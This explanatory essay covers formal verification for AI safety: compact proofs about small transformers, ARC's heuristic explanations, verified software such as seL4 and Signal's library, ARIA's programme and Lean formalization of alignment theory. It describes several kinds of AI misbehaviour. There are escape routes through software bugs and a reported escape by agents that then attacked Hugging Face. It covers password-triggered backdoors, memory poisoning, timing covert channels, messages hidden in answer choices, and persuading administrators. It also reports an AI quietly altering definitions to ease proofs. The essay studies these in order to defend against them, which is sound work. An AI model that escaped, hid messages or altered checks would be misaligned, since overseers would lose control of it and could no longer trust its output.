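A robustness proof covers only inputs close to a given input, and it doesn't show that the network's answer for that input was right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved guarantees about a trained network's accuracy across all its possible inputs. Unlike generalization bounds from learning theory, these proofs use the weights of a particular network.

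Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights. On average, they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

The researchers then worked out how the networks do it, which is the aim of a field called mechanistic interpretability. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, so that each number gets about 3.4 times as much as a number smaller by 1. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the network usually outputs the largest.

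Each proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from a network's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that this bound is correct for any weights. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the program. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
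|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic strategy relies on the fact that a transformer of this type must get an input right if it gets a certain set of simpler inputs right. For the input 5, 17, 40, 9, the simpler inputs are those that end in 9, include 40, and otherwise contain only 40, 9 and at most one of 5 and 17. The program therefore has to consider only three different numbers at a time, or about 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴.

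The sub-cubic strategies consider only two numbers at a time. They rely on the finding that the attention a number gets depends almost entirely on its size, and they assume the worst case for everything they leave out.

Assuming the worst about each part separately loses precision, as it did with the two ReLUs. Suppose y is 0 or 10 and z is 0 or 1. One part of a network contributes y and another contributes z − y, so the total is z, which is never below 0. But adding the lowest values of the two parts, 0 and −10, gives a lower bound of −10.

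The averaging trick avoids this. For a given y, the second part averages 0.5 − y. Moving this average to the first part makes the first part always 0.5 and leaves z − 0.5 in the second. Since z − 0.5 is at least −0.5, the bound is now 0. The trick raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

Some of the imprecision is harder to remove. The attention between every pair of numbers forms a table, which the network computes by multiplying several matrices. One simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the table and is about 600 times stronger than the next. A very short proof would replace each matrix with its own simplest pattern and bound the leftovers. But assuming the leftovers combine in the worst possible way makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof shows almost nothing about accuracy.

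The parts of the network that the explanation leaves out look like random noise. Such noise rarely combines in the worst possible way, but Gross and colleagues had no short proof that it doesn't do so here. They suspect that larger networks will often have this problem.

These networks are small enough to test on every input, so a shorter proof was unnecessary. The bounds are also weaker than they look when measured by error rate. The true error rate averages 0.08%, but the cubic proof only shows that it is at most 4.69%, almost 60 times higher.

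The method may be more useful for testing how well people understand a network. The bounds tended to be tighter for networks that more closely matched the researchers' description. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network. It cites later projects by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that use the same method.

### Estimates instead of proofs

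The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, thinks provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof must allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the network's behavior. Proving that a hidden pattern doesn't exist is hard even in pure mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0, though almost everyone expects it.

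ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which estimate a quantity instead of proving a bound on it. They rest on a presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated unless someone points out a connection. One of ARC's examples estimates the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. A digit averages 4.5, so the first estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If someone shows that the first digit is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. If the second turns out to be 4, the estimate returns to 90, and it becomes exact once all 20 digits are known.

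ARC compares explanations using surprise accounting, which measures how much each one leaves to chance. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. An explanation's total surprise is the number of bits needed to specify it plus the surprise that remains once one accepts it.

ARC applies this to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The output turns out to be true for all 256 possible inputs. There are several ways to explain this:

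- **No explanation.** Each output might as well be a coin flip, so the surprise is 256 bits.
- **The last gate is an OR.** It could have been an AND, so this costs 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs gives true ¾ of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25 bits. The total is 107.25.
- **The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern.** This costs another 15 bits and raises the chance of "true" to about 78%. The total is 107.17, which is hardly better.
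- **Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other.** This costs 7 more bits but leaves no surprise, because one half is now the exact opposite of the other, so one of them is always true. The total is 23 bits.

Only the last explanation is also a proof. The bit counts depend on which alternatives we consider. The OR gate would take more than 1 bit if other kinds of gate had been possible, and it's much less clear which alternatives to consider in a real neural network.

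ARC tested the approach on the transformers that find the largest number. Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. For larger networks, ARC wants to find explanations automatically by training them alongside the network to minimize total surprise. ARC's executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

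An estimate can be closer to the truth than a proven bound, but it can also be wrong. If a network behaves badly only when a prompt contains a secret password that nobody has found, an estimate could be reassuring but badly mistaken, while a proof about all prompts would cover those containing the password. ARC hopes that an explanation trained alongside the network would have to account for backdoors like this. Estimates are more attractive for ordinary failures, because an estimate near the true error rate of 0.08% may be more useful than a proof that the rate is below 4.69%.

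### Could this work for a frontier model?

The largest network in the table of competition results is VGG16, with 138 million weights. Since 2025, the largest open language models have had about a trillion weights, more than 7,000 times as many. Leading companies rarely publish the sizes of their models. The transformers in the compact proofs are over 100 million times smaller than a trillion-weight model. In September 2026, the team behind NeuralSAT, another competitor, proposed a version of zonotopes for large GPT models, but none of the competition's benchmarks includes a text generator.

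Text is also harder to cover than images. A verifier can handle 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images at once because they all lie in a box around one image, but prompts don't. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier may have to try them all if it treats the model as a black box. To avoid this, the verifier needs a set of prompts with a simple structure, such as those that follow a fixed grammar.

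Even with unlimited computing power, people would still have to specify which answers are bad. Robustness is popular partly because it avoids this problem by only comparing a network's answers with each other. A chatbot that gives the same harmful answer to every prompt is therefore perfectly robust. This specification problem is one reason critics such as Hatfield-Dodds doubt that formal verification will do much for AI safety.

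The safeNLP benchmark shows that a property can be hard to specify even when proofs are fast. One of its networks should recognize when a user asks whether a chatbot is a robot, however they word the question. There is no mathematical definition of "means the same", so the benchmark's creators generated rewordings of each question, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contains them all. α,β-CROWN settled every safeNLP problem within the 20-second limit for each. But some points in the box don't correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. A rewording that nobody generated may also lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

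The tools are already useful where engineers can state the property they want. In one benchmark, networks predict settings for a power grid, and the verifier must determine whether small changes in demand can push those settings too far past limits such as the capacity of a line. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 problems. It also settled all 80 problems about the stability of a controller for a simulated drone. However, the drone proofs use a second small network to model how the drone flies, so they depend on a world model, as the water tank theorem did.

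Compact proofs also need a way to score every answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection, one of ARC's proposed uses for heuristic explanations, might not need one. It would explain how a model produces its normal behavior and flag any answer the explanation doesn't account for. People wouldn't have to define harm, but they would have to decide which behavior to treat as normal, and the method might flag a harmless new task as easily as a dangerous one.

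## Proofs about the software that surrounds AI systems

Nobody can prove much about a network with a trillion weights, but the network can't do anything without other software. It runs on an operating system, sends data over encrypted connections and opens only the files that access rules allow. Engineers have proved theorems about this kind of software for decades, and AI has recently made the proofs much easier to produce.

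### Why ordinary software is easier to verify

Programmers usually decide what a program should do before they write it. For example, an access rule might let a program read a file only if the file's owner has given permission. "File", "owner" and "permission" all refer to records in the computer, so stating the rule formally is fairly routine. Nobody writes a rule like this for each of a chatbot's answers, and even if someone did, training wouldn't guarantee that the network followed it.

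Cryptography is even better suited to proof, because published standards define its algorithms mathematically. Proofs are useful here because the code people run rarely looks like the standard. Programmers rewrite it to suit particular processors and to keep its running time from revealing the secret key. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, formal verification shows that such code meets its mathematical specification for every input that satisfies the stated preconditions.

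Engineers can also redesign software to make it easier to verify. They often put the parts that matter most for security into a small core and prove theorems only about that. Developers can't easily do the same with a trained network.

### seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is a core of this kind. It is a microkernel, the smallest part of an operating system, which shares out memory and controls which programs can communicate. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its C code does only what an abstract description of the kernel permits. The description is a sound overapproximation of the code, as the tank model was meant to be for the tank. The difference is that C code follows exact rules, so a proof assistant can check the match.

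*AI could make formal verification economically viable* (2025) reports that verifying 8,700 lines of C required 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, verifying an operating system with 30 million lines of code would take about 69,000 person-years.

A proof about C code doesn't cover the compiler, which turns C into processor instructions. A compiler bug could make a correct program unsafe. Xavier Leroy's CompCert, a C compiler written and verified in Rocq, addresses this problem. Its main theorem is that the compiled program behaves only in ways that the original C program allows. The first version had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years over five years, according to *CompCert4Lean* (2026).

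There is some evidence that such proofs help against real attackers. In its HACMS program, the American defense research agency DARPA put verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attack by hired hackers.

AI agents are now changing how much work these proofs take. *CompCert4Lean* describes how one researcher directed several coding agents at once to move CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The corresponding part of the current Rocq version has 149,038 lines. Moving a proof is easier than inventing one, because the original shows which lemmas work. Running more agents didn't always help, because if an early definition was wrong, other agents built on it, and repairing it later could ruin a lot of finished work.

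Newer proofs also tend to be longer. *SafeJIT* (2026) verifies an engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. The proof has about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or 75 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. The ratio is higher partly because the proof covers two types of processor and extends to the machine code. At seL4's pace, a proof of this length would take almost 50 person-years to write.

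### Signal's encryption library

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had verified the core of the encryption code in the messaging app Signal, the best-known result of this kind so far. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) introduced the system of agents, AlphaProof Code. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol as Signal.

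The way Signal changes its keys shows what there was to prove. In a simplified version, two phones share a key k₁ for the first message and compute each later key from the one before:

kₙ₊₁ = f(kₙ)

The phones delete each key after using it. The function f is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so a thief who copies k₅ can't work out k₄ or read earlier messages. The thief can still compute k₆ and every key after it, so the phones also occasionally exchange new random secrets and mix them into the key. Once the thief no longer has access to the phone, the next exchange prevents them from computing later keys.

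DeepMind's specifications cover both kinds of protection, as well as message secrecy and proof of who sent each message. They apply to two parts of the protocol, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. The first, PQXDH, lets two phones agree on their first secret, and the second, the Triple Ratchet, changes the keys afterwards. Both include methods meant to resist future quantum computers, though PQXDH still relies on older cryptography to confirm users' identities.

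Tom's Hardware and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe the work in roughly these steps:

1. Agents wrote Lean definitions of how an Arm processor's instructions, its memory and Linux programs behave.
2. Researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
3. The project produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol.
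4. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled library, instruction by instruction, does what the specifications require.
5. Agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review.

The verification took four weeks. (The summary of DeepMind's announcement gives "over three million" lines, about half the total in press accounts.) Because the proofs are about the compiled instructions, nobody has to trust the compiler. Most earlier work on Signal did not go this far. According to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026), a 2016 analysis by Cohn-Gordon and colleagues proved properties of the protocol's design, but a program can implement a secure design incorrectly.

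About 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions remain in the trusted base. That is 0.4% of the total, but it's three times as long as seL4's C code, and a mistake in those lines could change what the theorems mean.

The proofs also leave out several ways of reading someone's messages:

| Attack | Do the proofs cover it? |
|---|---|
| Someone records encrypted messages in transit | Yes |
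| A thief copies the current keys, then loses access to the phone | Yes, for earlier messages and for later ones once the keys have recovered |
| A thief keeps access to the phone | No, because the thief can read whatever the owner can |
| Someone breaks one of the basic ciphers or finds a bug in its code | No, because the proofs assume that these components work |
| Someone adds code to the app that copies messages before it encrypts them | No, because that code is outside the library |
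| Someone exploits a flaw that exists only in the iPhone version | No, because the proofs are about a Linux version |

### How much the Signal result shows

DeepMind tested its specifications by reintroducing two old bugs into a separate copy of Signal's code. In both cases, AlphaProof Code proved that the altered version was insecure, which is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove it secure. These proofs also show that the specifications aren't trivially true, since they exclude at least some bad programs. But the researchers already knew about both bugs, so the test doesn't show that the specifications would exclude a kind of flaw nobody had thought of.

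Comparing four weeks with 20 person-years is also unfair. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google declined to disclose the cost and that DeepMind's researchers admitted they had a head start. The Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code, and the public project Signal Shot had been working since April 2026 towards verifying the whole app in Lean.

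Swarat Chaudhuri, a DeepMind researcher, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. Signal will also keep changing its code, and each new release will need new proofs. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes automatic checks, already in place for some of Signal's earlier proofs, that report an error whenever a change breaks a proof.

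AI can also prove some of what DeepMind assumed. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, which took 11.4 hours and about $467 to verify a lower-level library used in Signal. People first had to supply a set of trusted facts about arithmetic and specifications for the library's public functions. The proof covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions for particular processors. Proofs like this could replace assumptions that code is correct, but not the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve.

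CryptoProver works in Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Verus normally accepts answers from z3, a large program, without checking them in a small kernel. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that AI agents built verified checkers for these answers, so z3 no longer had to be trusted for the packages they tried. The paper warns that agents "can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software", because the specifications are now less reliable than the proof checking.

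DeepMind's researchers similarly put most of their effort "not into proofs but into specifications", according to their paper as quoted by Tom's Hardware. They also found that writing specifications for real code was a "stress test for the literature" on cryptography.

Specifications can be wrong even when a published standard exists. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, reported three bugs in the verified part of the libcrux library. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. Symbolic Software is in a bitter dispute with the library's developers, who had just written that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. If the report is right, even a perfect proof would have shown only that the code matched a mistaken specification.

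### ARIA's change of plan

The British research agency ARIA originally meant to use proofs to control AI systems themselves. It launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI". The programme had three parts: tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs; AI systems trained to use those tools; and applications in areas such as power grids.

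The applications also had a political purpose. ARIA hoped they would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which would let an output through only if it came with a safety guarantee.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before the application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have most of the skills the programme needed, so a separate team to develop those skills was worth much less. He had already concluded that he would probably reject every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

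Dalrymple also wanted the tools to cover more than the control of physical systems. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send data over their own wires but now often use the internet, and AI lets more people attack them. He chose computer security partly because it produces results faster, and he expected AI to change society sooner than he had once thought.

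Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, has since become its director. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised thesis from May 2026, gives a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some left for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The thesis sets out plans but reports no finished applications.

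Much of the planned toolkit is for AI agents that write proofs on a huge scale. One part is a database that can refuse a new entry unless it comes with a proof. Another is software to help people examine specifications by showing them hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. Ammann expects people to work mainly on examining specifications as AI takes over the proofs, as happened in the Signal project.

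Dropping the machine-learning part now looks like a good decision. Companies had their own reasons to train models that write proofs, and within a year these models were formalizing research papers. This happened without public money, and sooner than expected in the original plan.

ARIA said it stopped relying on gatekeepers because countries were unlikely to agree on one in time, so the decision doesn't show that a gatekeeper would fail. But the new plan uses proofs for a different purpose. A verified firewall protects one target and leaves the AI free to act elsewhere, whereas a gatekeeper would stand between a powerful AI and everything it could affect.

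A firewall is easier to adopt, though, because a water company can install one without any AI company's permission, while gatekeepers work only if the companies building the most powerful AI accept them. A firewall also needs a much simpler world model, since its specification can be about which data may pass. A gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI might need to predict effects on people's health or politics, which critics of guaranteed safe AI thought impossible. The new plan postpones this hardest part of the old one, although ARIA hasn't given that as a reason for the change.

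The programme still aims to return to physical systems. It suggests one specification that would limit the probability of harm relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing. In the chemical plant example, the saboteurs' attacks would then not count against the agent.

### What verified software does for alignment

Suppose an AI system has goals its developers didn't intend and tries to copy itself to a computer they don't control. It might look for a bug in the operating system, the password-protection code, or the access rules. If engineers have proved that no such bug exists, the AI won't find one, whatever its goals and however capable it is.

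Testing doesn't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI had tested the environment in which it ran its agents in July 2026, but the agents still escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

Some researchers have begun to verify software made for AI agents. *PerMIT* (2026) protects an agent's long-term memory, where an attacker might plant false instructions for the agent to follow later. One of its Lean theorems covers two runs that start from the same approved memory but face different attacks. If the record of each run meets a certain condition, the agent's logged actions and replies are the same in both. The theorem holds for any strategy the agent follows.

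A theorem like this covers only the attacker's influence, not whether the agent behaves well. An agent that sends its user's passwords to a stranger in both runs still satisfies it. *PerMIT* also lists ten differences between the Lean model and the system it describes, which helps readers decide how far to rely on the proof.

Misaligned systems can also do harm with the access people give them. If an assistant has permission to read someone's Signal messages, it sees them after the phone has decrypted them, and DeepMind's theorems are irrelevant. A coding agent can put a subtle flaw in a program it was asked to write. An AI that talks to an administrator may be able to persuade them to change the access rules. Encryption would also give two AI agents that used Signal to plan something harmful the same privacy as anyone else.

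A specification can leave out communication channels that involve no bug. For example, a program that isn't allowed to send messages to another program on the same computer could keep the processor busy to signal 1 and leave it idle to signal 0. The other program could read the message by timing its own work. If the formal model records only what is in memory, a proof that the two programs can't communicate would be valid, but they could still communicate this way.

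Developers can reduce these risks by giving an AI less access and by covering more channels in the specification. But an assistant with no access to messages can't answer them, and a longer specification is harder to review. AI can help with the review, though Ammann acknowledges that how much help people can get "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". An AI that wanted to keep a channel open wouldn't need to fake a proof if it could persuade people to approve a specification that didn't mention the channel.

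## How proof checking would fit into automated alignment research

People could write the definitions and the statement to be proved, AI systems could search for a proof, and a tool such as Comparator could confirm that the proof matches the statement. Because people would write the specification, an AI would have less opportunity to introduce a weak one without their noticing.

### A proposal for human-written targets

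*Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a 2026 proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, applies this method to alignment theory. Its author, a mathematician with some Lean experience, wanted to formalize work by researchers such as John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, along with older ideas from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Each result would come with these files:

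- a short article in ordinary mathematical language, written by a person, with only the definitions and the theorems or conjectures
- notes on any differences from the original source
- a target file in Lean, also written by a person, with `sorry` in place of all but trivial proofs
- a solution file, in which AI systems supply most of the proofs
- a configuration file for Comparator

The target file would also contain sanity-check lemmas, which are facts that should be true if the definitions are right. Before trusting a result, a reader would read the article and the target file, then run Comparator on the solution.

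The author had seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Comparator catches this if a person wrote the target, but if an AI wrote the target too, there is nothing independent to compare the solution with.

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a different arrangement for research in economics and computation, in which an AI writes both the formal statements and the proofs, and people check the statements against the original paper with an AI's help. This is quicker, but people are more likely to overlook a missing condition when checking someone else's statement than when writing their own. The Manifund author suggested testing how well people spot malicious formalizations, which would help in choosing between the two methods.

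The author also suggests formal bounties, in which a sponsor would publish a target file and pay anyone whose solution passes Comparator. The sponsor would lose money if the target had a loophole, because solvers would look for the easiest proof that passes.

The author asked for between $7,000 and $30,000, enough for two to six months of work. On 28 July 2026, the Manifund page showed no bids, and there has been no public sign of funding or finished files since.

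### A bound for quantilizers

Quantilizers are on the proposal's list of older MIRI ideas. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces them with the example of an AI whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. An AI that maximizes profit would cause a crash if that made the most money. A quantilizer instead takes a trusted distribution of plans, such as those a human trader might choose, ranks the plans by profit, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

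Suppose one in 1,000 of the trader's plans would crash the market, and those plans are the most profitable. A maximizer always picks one of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks one of them 1% of the time, ten times as often as the trader. The informal claim is that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's, however badly profit measures what people want.

No Lean version of this claim seems to have appeared, but a target file could look like this:

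```lean
import Mathlib

noncomputable def quantilize {n : ℕ} (D : Fin n → ℝ) (q : ℝ)
    (i : Fin n) : ℝ :=
  min (D i) (max 0 (q - ∑ j ∈ Finset.Iio i, D j)) / q

theorem is_distribution {n : ℕ} (D : Fin n → ℝ) (q : ℝ)
    (trusted : D ∈ stdSimplex ℝ (Fin n))
    (pos : 0 < q) (le_one : q ≤ 1) :
    quantilize D q ∈ stdSimplex ℝ (Fin n) := sorry

theorem cost_bound {n : ℕ} (D cost : Fin n → ℝ) (q : ℝ)
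    (trusted : D ∈ stdSimplex ℝ (Fin n))
    (pos : 0 < q) (le_one : q ≤ 1) (harm : ∀ i, 0 ≤ cost i) :
    ∑ i, quantilize D q i * cost i ≤ (∑ i, D i * cost i) / q := sorry
```

`D` gives each of n plans a probability, and `stdSimplex` is Mathlib's name for the lists of nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. The plans are ordered from most to least profitable. `quantilize` goes down the list, taking each plan's probability until the total reaches q, then divides by q so the new probabilities sum to 1. `Finset.Iio i` is the set of plans before plan i, and `cost_bound` is the claim.

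A person has to read all of this, apart from the labels. Nobody needs to read the solution file.

`is_distribution` is a sanity check that would fail if `quantilize` always returned 0, although `cost_bound` would still hold. But both theorems would hold if `quantilize` copied the trader. To rule this out, the author could add a lemma that a plan gets probability 0 if the plans before it already add up to q.

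The theorem is false without the condition `harm`, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the trader is equally likely to pick a plan that does 100 units of harm or a less profitable one that does 100 units of good. The trader's expected harm is 0, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks the harmful plan. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows more generally that the guarantee depends on a limit to how much good the AI's goal leaves out.

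A reader also has to decide what counts as a plan, because the Lean code is the same whether a plan covers one day or ten. If the AI quantilizes each day's trades separately with q = 0.1, a particular ten-day sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was for the trader, compared with at most 10 times if each plan covers all ten days.

Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks. They did better than maximizers on all three. On two of the tasks, including the only one that met the theorem's conditions, they did somewhat worse than an agent that simply imitated people. A trained quantilizer is trained on only a sample of human behavior and copies it imperfectly, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

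### When the method saves work

For quantilizers, the method saves almost no work, because the proof is shorter than the target file and anyone who can read the file can follow it. Each plan's new probability is at most its old probability divided by q, so multiplying by the costs and summing over plans gives the bound. Human-written targets are useful when the statement is short and the proof is long.

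In *Clawristotle*, a pair of formalization projects from 2026, a person chose each theorem, fixed the definitions and audited the final statement, while AI agents did the rest. One of the theorems takes a single sentence to state in a textbook, but its proof took thousands of lines of Lean, 35 days and about $15,000.

Another good example, from alignment theory, is Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents, which are variables that summarize what several observations have in common. For instance, temperature explains why air samples from two corners of a room behave alike, and either sample is enough to measure it. In 2025, they announced a proof that if a noisy summary of this kind exists, so does one with almost no noise. *Natural Latents* explains that they rewrote a paper because of this result. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step that nobody could repair,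 which is now acknowledged in the title of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

In August 2026, after about a month of work with AI systems, Lorell published a Lean proof of a stronger version. The proof shows that the noise-free summary's error is at most 1,771 times the noisy one's. Volunteers using AI later reduced the factor to below 7. Lorell didn't write the first proof out in prose, because it was too ugly.

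Another researcher had already formalized the same conjecture by hand. They added a little code to connect the new proof to their own statement, ran Comparator, and concluded that they didn't need to trust any AI output. This is the Manifund proposal's method, and it independently checked a result whose first proof had failed.

People can misread even short statements. A participant who extended the theorem to more than two observations read the definitions and was happy with them. They later noticed that the theorem was about summaries recoverable from all but one of the observations, when they had meant summaries recoverable from any single observation.

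Long definitions make such mistakes much more likely. Suppose a careful reader misses a serious error in one line out of every 1,000, independently of the others. The chance of at least one missed error is then 2% for a 20-line target and 99.3% for a 5,000-line target. The specifications and machine definitions for Signal ran to about 26,000 lines, long enough that reading them is a research project in itself.

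One way to reduce the reading is to describe an object by its properties instead of its construction. The Manifund author would allow `sorry` in place of a definition if the surrounding theorems and lemmas specify its meaning well enough. Another way is to reuse definitions, so that many projects share the work of checking them. Tau Ceti, a Lean library written by AI systems with a roadmap controlled by people, is meant for reuse. However, it is explicitly not meant to get the kind of curation that Mathlib gets, so someone would still have to check the definitions that a safety theorem uses.

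### One bit of influence

Even an AI that gives only correct answers can influence people by choosing which correct answer to give. If 1,000 programs meet a specification, the choice among them can carry a hidden message of about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is both correct and unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit.

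The argument depends on several premises:

1. The specification excludes every harmful answer.
2. The checker accepts an answer only with a valid proof that no other answer meets the specification.
3. Nothing else gets out. People must not see the proof, because there are many ways to write one, and the time the AI takes must not reveal anything either.
4. The AI has no say in the question.

Some tasks fit these premises well, such as listing a number's prime factors in increasing order or counting the solutions to an equation. Writing programs, plans or essays doesn't, because there are usually many good answers. One could ask for the first acceptable program in alphabetical order, but proving that no earlier program works is often much harder than writing a good one. Ammann also suggests a weaker requirement, limiting the AI's choice instead of eliminating it. For example, with 15 acceptable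 answers and the option to decline, the AI has 16 options, so its choice can convey at most 4 bits of information.

The limit applies to each question separately, so over 1,000 questions an AI could send up to 1,000 bits by choosing which ones to decline. That is enough for a sentence or two. Even a single bit can matter a great deal if people urgently need the answer.

One critic of guaranteed safe AI asked what fraction of economically valuable work has answers that are provably correct and unique. That fraction is probably small, but checking theorems meets that description well. Given a target statement, an AI can prove it, disprove it or decline. If the axioms are consistent, at most one of the first two is possible, so the verdict carries at most one bit.

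This protection disappears if people read the proof to learn from it, as the researchers working on natural latents hope to do. It also doesn't cover an AI that suggests definitions, because there are many reasonable ones to choose from.

### How much alignment research consists of theorems?

Nobody seems to have measured this, but published research agendas give some idea. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by Geoffrey Irving and others, focuses more on theory than most. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Its areas of interest include scalable oversight (methods such as debate), learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory and the "personas" that language models adopt. The first four involve a lot of mathematics, and theorems about debate or cooperating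 programs could go through the Manifund pipeline.

But Resolution wants to prove theorems that make assumptions about training, then bring real training closer to those assumptions. It doesn't aim to prove safety guarantees for neural networks. Its founders value proofs as a way to filter research ideas and think a proof is worth a thousand experiments. They also expect their theories to be toy versions of reality, so more experiments could still be useful even after a formal proof. For now, they want AI to do mostly informal mathematics, and they suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

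The organization's agent foundations team is further from formal proof. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says the team is trying to create new theory for understanding minds and that it's unclear how much AI will help. The Manifund author similarly thinks theoretical AI safety is mostly at a "pre-formalization stage", where the difficulty is turning philosophical questions into mathematical ones, and concedes that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system.

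A proof checker can verify even less of the work outside theory. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that fuzzy tasks, which lack a clear standard of success, are pervasive in alignment research. Theorems therefore seem to be a small part of the field, though a few agendas depend on them.

### Do checkable questions crowd out important ones?

If AI systems can prove theorems easily, researchers may be tempted to work on whatever they can state as a theorem. One participant in the natural latents work admitted using a lot of AI computation on the problem despite thinking it wasn't very important to the wider research program. The newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly says that venture capital for Lean "doesn't turn into AI security gains by default".

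The usual reply is that a machine-checked result frees people to work on something else. It did so in the natural latents project: the same participant said the problem had taken little of their time, and nobody had to search thousands of lines for another invalid step. *The Plan − 2025 Update*, which covers the research behind natural latents, predicts that human understanding will be the main limit on progress, partly because people have to tell real advances from worthless output. If so, saving reviewers' time is valuable even when the theorem is minor.

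Checked results could also help with fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues want to test AI agents on research questions that have known answers but are hard for a non-expert to judge. The failed proof from 2025 is a good candidate because its authors believed it and it has a known error. Researchers could use a collection of such cases to measure how often an AI reviewer notices a mistake in alignment theory.

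Proof checking can give researchers more time for questions such as whether a theorem's assumptions hold for real models, but it gives them no incentive to investigate those questions. They are less likely to do so where money and prestige follow results that are easy to count. A company could publish 50 checked theorems about its oversight method without investigating whether its models meet the theorems' assumptions.
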